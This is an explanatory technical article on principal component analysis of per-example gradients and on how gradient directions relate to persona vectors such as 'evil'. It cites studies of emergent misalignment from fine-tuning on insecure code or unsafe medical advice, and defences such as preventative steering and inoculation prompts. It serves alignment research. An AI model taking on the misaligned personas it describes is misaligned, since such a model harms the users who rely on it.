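# Principal component analysis of per-example gradients: does training pressure lie in a few directions?

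## What the test asks and the ideas it uses

Principal component analysis of per-example gradients is a way to study a training set through the changes its examples would make to a model. Fine-tuning trains a working language model further on a smaller collection of examples, often a few thousand questions with answers. Each example, taken alone, would change the model slightly. The analysis shows whether thousands of these small changes all go in the same direction, fall into a few shared directions, or each go in a different one. If examples share a direction, researchers can then check whether it matches one already linked to a behaviour, such as an "evil" persona.

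Fine-tuning often teaches a model more than the examples contain, which is one reason to ask whether training pressure lies in a few directions. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models on unsafe medical advice and found that unsafe answers spread to questions about do-it-yourself repairs, a subject absent from the training data. After a standard rescaling of the percentages, the rate of unsafe answers in one domain was close to a linear function of the rate in the other. But forecasting the spread this way requires the rate of unsafe medical answers, which nobody can measure until after fine-tuning. Researchers can compute gradients beforehand, on the untouched model. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe the broader goal of inspecting a dataset before optimisation and deciding which behaviours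 the model may learn from it. They use statistical tests on concepts found inside the model instead of gradients.

Gradients can also show what a defence changes. Developers can keep a model from learning a bad trait by inducing the trait during fine-tuning, either with a vector added to the model's internal activity or with a prompt that asks for the trait, and then removing the vector or prompt afterwards. Both defences can work, but they may not alter the learning signal in the same way. To compare them, *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) decomposed the change that each makes to the gradient.

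### Loss, gradient and batch

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how badly it predicted the text that actually came. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A token that the model thought certain adds nothing to the loss; a token to which it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

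The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. It is a vector with one component per weight, and it points in the direction where the loss rises most steeply. Training moves the weights along the negative gradient, called the descent direction. If the negative gradient has a positive component along some direction, training pushes the model in that direction.

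Training seldom takes its examples one at a time. It takes a batch of $B$ examples, averages their gradients $g_1, \dots, g_B$, and makes a single step of size $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i .$$

Each $g_i$ is a per-example gradient, and the average of these gradients can hide large differences between them. Suppose a model has only two weights and four examples all have the descent direction (3, 0). Their average is (3, 0). Four other examples with descent directions (3, 4), (3, −4), (3, 4) and (3, −4) also average to (3, 0), so the model takes the same step, even though the larger component of each direction has cancelled out. *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning* (2020) treats the batch gradient as an estimate of the mean of a distribution of gradients. Recovering that distribution requires the individual gradients before they are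 averaged. The naive way to get them, which *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (2015) describes before proposing a more efficient one, is to run back-propagation (the procedure that works backwards from the loss to the gradients) once for every example, with a batch size of one.

### Activations, cosines and components

The model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token position it carries a vector of some thousands of numbers, called the hidden activation. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Taking the gradient of the loss with respect to this vector, instead of the weights, gives an activation gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the activation at that layer and position changed slightly.

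Behavioural directions are vectors in activation space, with a few thousand entries each. A gradient over millions of weights is in a different space, so it has no angle with them. Any result about "training pressure" therefore depends on the training-pressure vector, the vector a researcher has chosen to represent how one example pushes the model to change.

For two vectors in the same space, the usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity,

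$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. It ignores length. The vector (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 with the horizontal axis, and the square of that, 0.36, is the share of its squared length that lies along the axis. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two directions drawn at random are almost always close to perpendicular. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives the spread of their cosine as $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 to 0.020 for models whose residual stream has 4,096 to 2,560 dimensions. A cosine of 0.1 is thus five or six standard deviations away from chance, and it still places only 1% of a vector's squared length along the direction in question.

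Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions that account for most of a cloud of vectors. Stack one training-pressure vector per example as the rows of a matrix. For any unit direction $u$, the share of the cloud's squared length that lies along it is

$$\text{share}(u) = \frac{\sum_i (g_i \cdot u)^2}{\sum_i \|g_i\|^2}.$$

The first component, PC1, is the direction $u$ with the largest share. Each later component has the largest share among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Standard PCA first subtracts the mean vector, which matters for gradients because the mean is the push that the examples have in common.

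In the first set of four examples, PC1 is horizontal and carries all of the squared length. In the second set, the total squared length is 100, of which 36 lies along the horizontal and 64 along the vertical, so PC1 is vertical and carries 64%. The second batch still moves the model horizontally, so the strongest component can be at right angles to the average step. A component also has no sign of its own, since $u$ and $-u$ have equal shares. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering models, chooses the sign by flipping the component whenever examples of the wanted behaviour score lower on it than the others do.

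In real training sets, some kinds of example share gradient directions. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, computed weight gradients for 5,000 instruction-and-answer pairs over 2.2 million trainable weights and used them to find 500 directions. Instead of PCA, he used sparse dictionary learning, which approximates each example's gradient by combining a few directions that need not be perpendicular. He then scored each direction by the average cosine between the gradients of the 20 examples that drew on it most. Five directions scored above 0.5, all for formulaic tasks such as grammar correction and simple arithmetic. Another 457 scored below 0.1, and Rosser regards most of these as noise or overly broad mixtures. This is some evidence that examples calling for the same routine operation exert similar training pressure, while many others share little that the method could find.

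### How researchers tie a direction to a behaviour

A behavioural direction is usually the mean activation when the model shows a behaviour minus the mean activation when it does not. For character traits, the common method is the one Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, and the resulting direction is called a persona vector.

Grant and colleagues followed the recipe for "evil". The model answers a set of questions twice, once under a standing instruction to be an evil assistant and once under an instruction to be a helpful one. A second model judges how evil each answer is on a scale from 0 to 100. A pair of answers survives only if the evil one scores at least 50 and the other less than 50. For every surviving answer the researchers average the activations over the tokens of the response, and then they subtract, layer by layer:

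$$v_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{neutral}} .$$

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of answers have in common. If the evil answers average (5, 1) and the neutral ones average (2, 1), the vector is (3, 0). The second coordinate, which might reflect the topic of the questions, cancels out. Any other difference between the two sets stays in the vector. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) suggests, for instance, that persona vectors may be partly entangled with a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

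The recipe can also fail. When Grant and colleagues tried it on a small model, Qwen3-4B, the judge rated none of 1,000 responses as evil, because the model had nearly always refused. The resulting direction separated refusals from normal answers, and adding it to the model produced incoherent text. They obtained a working vector only by running Qwen3-4B on evil answers written by a different model and recording its activations.

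Steering exposed the bad vector, and it is also the main evidence that a good vector is related to behaviour. The experimenter adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream while the model writes, and a judge scores the output. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this for four traits in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish training snapshots, and ran random and shuffled controls. Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early snapshots still steered the finished model. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that trait scores rise steadily as the multiple increases.

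Steering shows that the direction influences what a model writes, but the evidence is less uniform on whether a model moves along that direction when it learns the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a case where it does. A "student" model trained on number sequences from a "teacher" instructed to display a trait, and over the first 1,000 training steps the shift in the student's activations became closely aligned with the teacher's trait vector. For students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the alignment stayed near 0.1. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) relays a finding by Drake and Eberstadt that the outcome depends on the fine-tuning method. Training a small set of added weights on insecure code moved a model along the persona direction, while training all the weights on the same data did not.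 The activation gradient on the starting model would be the same in both cases, because it depends on the model and the data, not on which weights are free to change.

### Concentration, alignment and causation

If the leading component of a gradient matrix resembles the "evil" persona vector, one might conclude that training on these examples makes the model evil by pushing it along that vector. This conclusion combines three claims. Concentration means that a few directions account for most of the matrix's squared length. Alignment means that the leading component points along the behavioural direction. Causation means that this part of the training pressure makes the model learn the behaviour.

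An analogy is ten people pushing a car in a courtyard, with the gate straight ahead. If all ten push on the same door, towards the side wall, their effort is concentrated but isn't directed at the gate. If all ten push from behind while the driver has the engine running and the car in gear, their effort is concentrated and directed at the gate, but the car would have gone through without them. The only way to find out whether their pushing matters is to have them stop and watch the car. Their pushing can also get the car out when most of it isn't directed at the gate. If nine people push sideways and one pushes from behind, that one person may be the reason the car gets out, since wheels roll forwards and hardly slide sideways.

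*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied PCA to several hundred activation vectors, most of them averages for a model playing one character, such as a bard or an analyst. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variance. The paper also computed the difference between the mean activation for the model's default assistant character and the average for the other roles. The similarity between this direction and PC1 exceeded 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models, and steering confirmed that the direction affects how readily a model takes on a role. The paper recommends the difference of means over PC1 for work on other models, because PC1 is not guaranteed to match this direction in them. Since the vectors are activations, the result describes how a model represents characters and does not show how training would change the model.

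*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) found that activation shifts with similar alignment to the shift produced by fine-tuning can differ greatly in their effect on behavior. It measured how often Llama-3.1-8B gives way to a cue in the prompt. Adding the fine-tuning shift raised the rate from 0.18 to about 0.87. A shift produced by putting a few turns of ordinary dialogue before the question had a cosine of 0.64 or 0.72 with the fine-tuning shift, depending on the layer, and raised the rate to 0.53 or 0.62. A third shift, measured on prompts that were not multiple-choice, had a similar cosine (0.70 or 0.68) but raised the rate only to 0.28. Rosser found a similar gap between how strongly examples agreed on a direction and how much that direction changed behavior. The examples agreed strongly (0.647) on his direction for yes-or-no answers, but it could raise such answers only from 39% to 51%,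 although it could suppress them entirely. The direction for bulleted lists had an agreement of 0.103 and raised lists from 33% of responses to 94%.

In all of these interventions, the experimenter alters a model that is not being trained and records how its output changes. Testing a claim about learning requires intervening in the training itself. The experimenter changes the gradient component during fine-tuning, does the same along a random direction for comparison, and checks which trait the model has afterward.

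## Which vector stands for the pressure from one example

A gradient matrix needs one row for each training example, and at least five vectors could fill that row. The first two are the example's weight gradient and its activation gradient at one layer. The third is a gradient difference, which is the example's gradient under a changed training condition, such as an added steering vector, minus its gradient under the ordinary condition. The fourth is the optimiser's step, the change that the training algorithm makes to the weights, which is seldom a plain multiple of the gradient. The fifth is the resulting change in a layer's activations.

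| Vector | Size | Work for each example | Comparison with a behavioural direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight gradient | One entry per trainable weight | One forward and one backward pass, with heavy storage | Only on one side of some weight matrices |
| Activation gradient | Width of the residual stream, at each token | One forward and one backward pass | Yes, at the same layer |
| Gradient difference | Same as the gradients subtracted | Two forward and two backward passes | Yes, if both are activation gradients |
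| Optimiser's step | One entry per trainable weight | As for the weight gradient, plus the optimiser's saved state | Same limits as the weight gradient |
| Change in activations | Width of the residual stream, at each token | A backward pass, a trial update and a forward pass before and after it | Yes, at the same layer |

A weight gradient takes far more storage than an averaged activation gradient. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has about 14 billion weights, but its residual stream has only 5,120 dimensions. Xu (2026), in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, puts the storage for the weight gradients of 512 examples at about 2 terabytes for a model with a billion weights. One averaged activation gradient for each of those examples would take about 10 megabytes in total at a width of 5,120.

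*LESS* (2024), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, shrinks weight gradients in two steps. It first trains only low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices added to a frozen model. For Llama-2-7B, this cuts the gradient to less than 2% of the model's size. It then multiplies the gradients by a random matrix, which shortens them while roughly preserving their inner products. A researcher can still use the shortened vectors to compare examples, but a principal component of these vectors no longer directly specifies a change to particular weights.

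### The two sides of a weight gradient

Most of a language model's weights belong to linear layers, which multiply an input vector $x_t$ at each token position by a matrix $W$ to give $y_t = W x_t$. Let $\delta_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $y_t$, the backward signal that arrives at the layer during back-propagation. Raising the weight in row $a$ and column $b$ by a small amount raises output $a$ by that amount times input $b$, so the loss changes at the rate $\delta_{t,a}\, x_{t,b}$. Doing this for every weight and adding up the tokens gives

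$$\nabla_W L = \sum_t \delta_t \, x_t^\top .$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix that contains every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other. *Backward Lens* (2024) derives this form for a single input, and *AGZO* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives it for a whole batch.

If a token has the backward signal (2, −1) and the input (1, 3), their outer product has the rows (2, 6) and (−1, −3). Both rows are multiples of the input and both columns are multiples of the backward signal, so the matrix has rank one. The gradient for a sequence of $T$ tokens is the sum of $T$ such matrices, so its rank is at most $T$. Grant and colleagues cut their sequences at 512 tokens, so one example's gradient for any weight matrix has rank at most 512, even if the matrix is thousands of entries wide.

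In practice, a few directions can capture nearly all of a layer's gradient. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on a sentiment dataset and projected each layer's gradient onto the leading directions of that layer's inputs. With ten or more directions, the cosine between the gradient and its projection was typically close to 1. The gradient's rows necessarily lie in the span of the inputs, but the finding that ten directions suffice is empirical. It also describes only the structure within one batch's gradient matrix, so it doesn't show that gradients from different examples share directions. A thousand examples could each have a rank-one gradient and still have no direction in common.

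Whether two examples do have a direction in common depends on both sides. For two gradients of one token each, the cosine between them is a product,

$$\cos(\delta x^\top, \delta' x'^\top) = \cos(\delta, \delta') \, \cos(x, x') ,$$

so they can only be similar if the backward signals and the inputs are both similar. Inputs tend to be similar for uninteresting reasons, because activations at a layer often share a large mean. *Hidden Boundary Motion in Transformer Optimization* (2026) estimated how much this matters in a transformer classifier. It multiplied the mean input by the gradient of the layer's bias (a constant that the layer adds to its output), and compared the result with the full weight gradient. The median cosine was 0.556, which corresponds to about 31% of the gradient's squared length. Some of the agreement between examples' weight gradients can therefore come from an average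 input that has little to do with what the examples teach.

Vectors this long are also noisy. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) advises against taking the cosine between two whole weight gradients in a large model, because noise and many weak directions often dominate it. It instead compares the leading right singular vectors of each layer's gradient matrix. These vectors lie in the space of the layer's inputs, so comparing them leaves out the backward signals.

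The position of a weight matrix determines which side of its gradient can be compared with a behavioural direction. Some matrices add their output to the residual stream, such as the last matrix of each layer's feed-forward block. Their backward signals are vectors in the residual stream, so a match with a behavioural direction means that training would make the layer add more or less of that direction. Other matrices take their input from the residual stream, usually after a normalisation step. A match on their input side means that the updated weights would respond to the behavioural direction when it is already present. *SAF-OPD* (2026) calls these the "write" and "read" subspaces of an update, and their structure can differ. The remaining sides, such as the input to the last feed-forward matrix, lie in other spaces and can't be compared with the behavioural direction.

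### Activation gradients and their differences

In the usual transformer design, the last feed-forward matrix of a layer adds its output to the residual stream, which gives the layer's final activation $h_t$. The matrix's backward signal $\delta_t$ is therefore exactly the activation gradient at that layer. This is one of the two factors in the weight gradient, and the other is the matrix's input. Leaving out the input removes the agreement that comes from a shared average input, but it also discards information about which inputs the new weights would respond to. The activation gradient can be compared directly with a persona vector, and Grant and colleagues measured it with only a forward and a backward pass over a few hundred sequences.

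A gradient difference takes twice as much compute as a single gradient, and it measures how the pressure from an example changes between two conditions, not the pressure itself. Suppose an example's descent direction at some layer is normally (1, 4), and adding a steering vector changes it to (−2, 4). The difference is (−3, 0), which is entirely horizontal, although both descent directions are mostly vertical. It omits the upward push that is present in both conditions. It also doesn't show whether the horizontal push changed sign, because a change from (5, 4) to (2, 4) gives the same difference even though training still pushes to the right. We therefore need the original gradients, as well as a principal component of their differences, to tell which way the model will move.

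### From the activation gradient to the change in activations

Training never moves an activation directly. It moves the weights, and the activations move as a consequence. The last feed-forward matrix of a layer shows what happens. One step of plain gradient descent changes it by $-\eta \sum_{t'} \delta_{t'} x_{t'}^\top$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If everything before the matrix stays fixed, its output at token $t$ changes by

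$$\Delta h_t = -\eta \sum_{t'} (x_{t'} \cdot x_t)\, \delta_{t'} .$$

The change at one token is a mixture of the activation gradients at all tokens, and those with similar inputs count most.

Grant and colleagues derive the general relation, in which all the weights up to layer $\ell$ can move. A step of gradient descent changes the weights by $\Delta\theta = -\eta \, \nabla_\theta L$, and if the step is small, the activation changes in proportion:

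$$\Delta h_t \approx J_t \, \Delta\theta, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial \theta} .$$

The Jacobian $J_t$ is a table with one row per activation dimension and one column per weight, and it gives the rate at which each weight moves each entry of the activation. Weights in later layers have no effect on $h_t$, so their columns are zero. The earlier weights influence the loss only through the activations at layer $\ell$, but they do so at every token position. By the chain rule, their gradient is a sum over positions:

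$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{t'} J_{t'}^\top \, \nabla_{h_{t'}} L .$$

Substituting this into the expression for $\Delta h_t$ gives

$$\Delta h_t \approx -\eta \, J_t J_t^\top \, \nabla_{h_t} L \; - \; \eta \sum_{t' \neq t} J_t J_{t'}^\top \, \nabla_{h_{t'}} L .$$

Here the activation gradient at token $t$ appears only in the first term, where a matrix multiplies it. The change would be parallel to the descent direction $-\nabla_{h_t} L$ if the loss depended on the layer through $h_t$ alone, so that the sum over other tokens vanished, and if $J_t J_t^\top$ were a multiple of the identity matrix, so that the weights could move the activation equally easily in every direction. Neither condition holds in a transformer. The model makes a prediction at every position, later positions draw on earlier ones through attention, and all positions use the same weights. Nothing in the architecture makes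 the weights equally able to move an activation in every direction.

The two vectors can even have opposite signs along a behavioural direction. Let the horizontal axis be that direction, and let token $t$ have the descent direction (1, 1). Suppose that $J_t J_t^\top$ multiplies the horizontal part by 9 and the vertical part by 1. Leaving out the learning rate, the token's own contribution is (9, 1). Suppose a second token has the descent direction (−2, 0), and the matrix linking the two tokens multiplies horizontal parts by 6. The second token contributes (−12, 0), so the total change at $t$ is (−3, 1). The activation at $t$ moves away from the behaviour, even though the token's own descent direction has a positive component along it.

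Grant and colleagues applied one step of plain gradient descent to all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any fine-tuning, using a single "evil" sequence, and measured how the activations on that sequence changed. Averaged across 100 sequences, the cosine between the change and the descent direction was positive. They conclude that the two vectors are not equivalent, but that the activation gradient is still meaningfully informative about the change. The cosine between the change and the "evil" persona vector became positive only in the later layers.

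They then repeated the step with a defence in place, which they removed before measuring the activations. With the steering vector as the defence, the change in activations had a lower cosine with "evil" than the undefended change in 88% of sequences at layer 16, and in all of them at layers 20 and 24. With an inoculation prompt, the shares at those layers were 67%, 93% and 93%, averaged over three prompts. A lower cosine means that the update pointed less towards "evil" than the undefended update did, but the cosine may still be positive. The shares also count small and large decreases equally.

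This is good evidence that the activation gradient gives the right sign for the effect of a defence on the first step, at least from layer 20 up, but weaker evidence about full training runs. The check used plain gradient descent on all the weights, whereas the fine-tuning runs in the same work used LoRA and the AdamW optimiser, whose steps differ from the gradient in ways described below. Measuring the change in activations directly under those settings would avoid the approximation, but would require a trial update for every example.

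### Tokens, loss and layer

An example of 300 tokens has 300 activation gradients at each layer, but each row of the matrix holds only one vector. For their PCA, Grant and colleagues averaged the gradient vectors over the tokens of each sequence. For most of their comparisons with persona vectors, they computed a cosine at every token and averaged the cosines. They warn that the cosine of the average gradient can differ from the average of the cosines. For example, if the behavioural direction is (1, 0) and three tokens have the descent directions (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−10, 0), the cosines are 1, 1 and −1, and their average is 0.33. The average vector is (−2.67, 0), whose cosine is −1. The results differ because averaging the cosines weights every token equally, whereas tokens with larger gradients have more influence on the average vector.

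The two measures also have different typical sizes. On Qwen3-4B, the cosine of the average gradient was 0.195 with a persona vector for pirate speech and −0.141 with one for hallucination. The average of the cosines on the same model was only 0.019 with the "evil" vector. The difference in traits may explain some of the gap, but averaging the vectors first also tends to increase the cosine's magnitude, because parts of the gradient that vary from token to token cancel out. A cosine of 0.2 in one study therefore may not indicate a stronger effect than a cosine of 0.02 in another if the studies averaged at different steps.

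There is an argument for averaging the vectors. If an experimenter adds a vector $v$ at every token position with strength $\epsilon$, the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t} L \cdot v ,$$

which depends only on the sum of the activation gradients. The component of the average gradient along $v$ therefore shows whether more of $v$ would lower the loss. No such identity holds for the average of the cosines, which Grant and colleagues treat as a stand-in for the sign of the sum. Its advantage is that a handful of badly predicted tokens cannot decide the result.

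The gradient also depends on which tokens count in the loss. Grant and colleagues count all of them, including the user's question, while OpenAI's fine-tuning service counts only the response. When they counted only the response, the average cosines with "evil" kept the same signs and order. The average went from 0.0122 to 0.0117 without a defence, from −0.0214 to −0.0173 with steering, and from 0.0023 to 0.0018 with prompts.

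In another of their experiments, the choice of which tokens to include in the loss made a large difference to what the model learned. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with a prompt saying that the model always speaks Spanish. The prompt kept the model from learning to answer in Spanish whether the loss covered all tokens or just the response. But the model learned to use capitals 35% as much as a model trained without the prompt when the loss covered all tokens, and 92% as much when it covered just the response. So a gradient matrix computed with one loss can be a poor guide to training with the other.

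A researcher must also choose a layer, since both the gradient and the persona vector differ from layer to layer. Steering at a single layer lowered the cosine with "evil" from that layer onward, so a measurement at an earlier layer could miss the effect. When Grant and colleagues steered at several layers in turn and measured the cosine at the steered layer, it was most negative at layer 4 (−0.0258) and layer 20 (−0.0214). On Qwen3-4B they repeated the measurement for pirate speech and hallucination at five layers between 20 and 29, and the sign did not depend on which of the five they used. Steering reversed the sign for pirate speech at every layer, and the cosine for hallucination without steering was negative at every layer.

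### What AdamW does to the gradient

AdamW, the optimiser that Grant and colleagues used for fine-tuning, keeps two running averages for every weight. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) writes out the full update. With $g_k$ for the batch gradient at step $k$ and all operations applied weight by weight, the averages are

$$m_{k+1} = \beta_1 m_k + (1-\beta_1)\, g_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = \beta_2 v_k + (1-\beta_2)\, g_k^2 .$$

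AdamW rescales both to correct for their starting value of zero, which gives $\hat m$ and $\hat v$, and then updates the weights:

$$\theta_{k+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_k - \eta \, \frac{\hat m_{k+1}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{k+1}} + \epsilon} .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero at each step.

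At the first step the corrected averages are $g$ and $g^2$, so the fraction is $g/(|g|+\epsilon)$, which is almost exactly the sign of $g$. Every weight therefore moves by almost the same amount, unless its gradient is so small that $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) describes such an exception late in the training of a small network, where AdamW behaved like gradient descent with momentum. In the usual case, a descent direction of (3, 0.01) becomes a step along (1, 1), and the cosine between them is 0.71.

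*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used the sign of the gradient to study the first step of fine-tuning on insecure code. It measured how far this step would raise the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The effect on each question correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the change that training produced up to 375 steps later, although much of this correlation arose because some questions are easier to shift than others whatever the data. The finished weight changes of three misaligned models aligned with the same target five to seven times less than the first step did, so the first step differed in direction from the total change even though it helped predict the effects of training.

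AdamW's step also depends on earlier batches, which makes it harder to use as the vector for a single example. According to *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), *LESS* handles this by first training on a small sample of the data and saving the two running averages, then computing the update that each candidate example would produce from that saved state. All candidates therefore share the same history, and with the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the saved average gets nine tenths of the weight in $m$ and the example's gradient gets one tenth. If a researcher applies PCA to these updates without subtracting their mean, the leading component may simply be the shared history.

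Accumulated steps can also have a common direction that the separate gradients lack. In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) trained a transformer with AdamW and found that one direction accounted for 60–80% of its long-run movement away from its starting weights. Single-batch gradients barely aligned with this direction, and the pattern disappeared when plain gradient methods replaced AdamW.

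Xu's later paper, on gradient-direction sensitivity, compares AdamW's updates with the gradients in two-layer transformers that learned arithmetic with remainders, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 97. Xu collected AdamW's changes to the attention weights over 20 successive checkpoints, along with the gradients at those checkpoints, and used singular value decomposition (SVD), the calculation behind PCA, to find the three leading directions of each set. Xu then moved the weights slightly along each direction and measured how much this changed the network's sensitivity to its inputs, as a sign of which features it was forming. The update directions had at most 3.5 to 9 times the effect of a random direction, depending on the operation. For the gradient directions, the peak averaged 121 to 220 times the effect of a random direction.

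The gap was more striking when one model learned four operations at once. The directions from AdamW's updates had only 0.1 to 0.9 times the effect of random ones, although the model mastered all four tasks. Directions from gradients computed separately for each task had 20 to 45 times the effect of random ones by the end of training. Xu attributes the failure of the updates to momentum, the rescaling of each weight, weight decay, and the cancellation of gradients from competing tasks.

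These results show that the choice between gradient and update can reverse a conclusion, but they do not prove that the gradient is the better guide to learning. The measure favours gradients by construction, since the gradient and the network's sensitivity to its inputs come from the same derivatives. Xu calls the highest single-task value, 648 times for the gradient at a single checkpoint, nearly tautological. The four-task comparison also makes two changes at once, replacing updates with gradients and treating the tasks separately instead of summing them. Cancellation between tasks would also affect an ordinary batch gradient, so AdamW may not explain the whole failure. The models are also tiny, with 131,072 attention weights.

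Xu also tested whether the directions mattered for learning. Confining the gradient of the attention weights to the three leading gradient directions made the model learn addition 2.2 times as fast, but confining it to three random directions made it learn 2.36 times as fast. Removing the leading directions from AdamW's finished step made the model learn 1.21 times as fast, but removing them from the gradient before AdamW processed it hardly changed the speed. The 1.21-times speed-up was a by-product of the optimiser, whose running averages still included the full gradient.

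## Computing the components, with and without subtracting the mean

Let $g_i$ be the training-pressure vector for example $i$, with the sign of the descent direction and with $D$ entries. Stack the $N$ vectors as the rows of an $N \times D$ matrix $G$ and take its singular value decomposition:

$$G = U S V^\top = \sum_k \sigma_k \, u_k v_k^\top .$$

The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are never negative. The $u_k$, with $N$ entries each, are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $v_k$, with $D$ entries each. The $v_k$ are the components, and $v_1$ is PC1. The score of example $i$ on component $k$ is $g_i \cdot v_k$, which equals $\sigma_k$ times the $i$-th entry of $u_k$. The squared scores on a component add up to $\sigma_k^2$, and the squared lengths of all the rows add up to $\sum_j \sigma_j^2$, so the explained share of component $k$ is

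$$f_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2} .$$

If four examples have the descent directions (3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0), (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1), each has a squared length of 10, for a total of 40. All four have a score of 3 on the first axis, so their squared scores sum to 36. On the second axis the scores are 1, −1, 0 and 0, and their squares sum to 2. The squared scores on the third axis also sum to 2. The products of scores on different axes sum to zero, so the axes are the components, and they account for 90%, 5% and 5% of the total squared length.

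*Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) applied this calculation to small language models during pretraining. Each row was the gradient of the mean loss on one of 512 validation sequences, taken with respect to the weight matrix that writes the last attention block's output to the residual stream. The degree of concentration differed for other weight matrices, but the paper's qualitative conclusions stayed the same.

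Some papers also apply the decomposition to the gradient of one weight matrix, without stacking examples. *Spectra* (2026) did this for models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights and found that about 1.5% of the directions had singular values roughly 10 to 100 times those of the rest. Like Lin and colleagues' result for GPT-2, this result describes a single gradient and doesn't compare examples.

### When the vectors are too long to store

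For weight gradients, $D$ can be in the billions while $N$ is a few hundred. The components then follow from a much smaller matrix, which contains the inner product of every pair of examples:

$$K = G G^\top, \qquad K_{ij} = g_i \cdot g_j .$$

Substituting the decomposition gives $K = U S V^\top V S U^\top = U S^2 U^\top$, because $V^\top V$ is the identity. The eigenvalues of $K$ are therefore the squared singular values of $G$, and the shares are exactly the same. For the four examples,

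$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 8 & 9 & 9 \\ 8 & 10 & 9 & 9 \\ 9 & 9 & 10 & 8 \\ 9 & 9 & 8 & 10 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Every row adds up to 36, so the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 36. The vectors (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) both have eigenvalue 2, and the fourth eigenvalue is 0. The nonzero eigenvalues are the same 36, 2 and 2 as before. For 512 examples, $K$ has 262,144 entries and takes up about a megabyte, whatever the size of the model.

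The eigenvectors of $K$ also lead back to the components, since

$$v_k = \frac{1}{\sigma_k} \sum_i u_{ik} \, g_i .$$

A weighted sum of gradients is the gradient of the same weighted sum of losses. The researcher can therefore recover a component over all the model's weights by multiplying each example's loss by its entry in $u_k$ and running back-propagation on the total, without storing per-example gradients.

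Filling in $K$ still requires the inner products. The inner product of two long gradients is the sum of the inner products for their separate layers, so a program can work through the model layer by layer. For a linear layer it doesn't even have to form the gradients. The gradient for one sequence is a sum of outer products of backward signals $\delta_t$ and inputs $x_t$, and the inner product of two such sums is

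$$\Big\langle \sum_t \delta_t x_t^\top, \; \sum_s \delta'_s x_s'^\top \Big\rangle = \sum_{t,s} (\delta_t \cdot \delta'_s)(x_t \cdot x'_s) .$$

The price is one term for each pair of tokens, or about 262,000 terms for two sequences of 512 tokens.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, used the inner-product matrix to follow the fine-tuning of speech-recognition models on five Chinese dialects. At each of 391 training steps, they computed one gradient per dialect, covering nearly the whole text decoder, and calculated the shares from the eigenvalues of the resulting 5 × 5 matrix. If rounding errors made an eigenvalue slightly negative, they set it to zero. Each gradient came from a batch of 128 utterances, which averaged out the differences between utterances in the same dialect.

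Another solution is random projection, which reduces each example's gradient to a short vector. *OmniTaskonomy* (Ge, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used a version called CountSketch on a model that both generates and interprets images. CountSketch randomly assigns each weight to one of $m$ buckets and gives it a random sign, then stores the sum of the signed gradient entries in each bucket. For example, suppose there are two buckets and the gradient is (3, 1, 0, 2). If the first and third entries go in one bucket, the second and fourth go in the other, and the signs are +, +, −, −, then the stored vector is (3 − 0, 1 − 2) = (3, −1).

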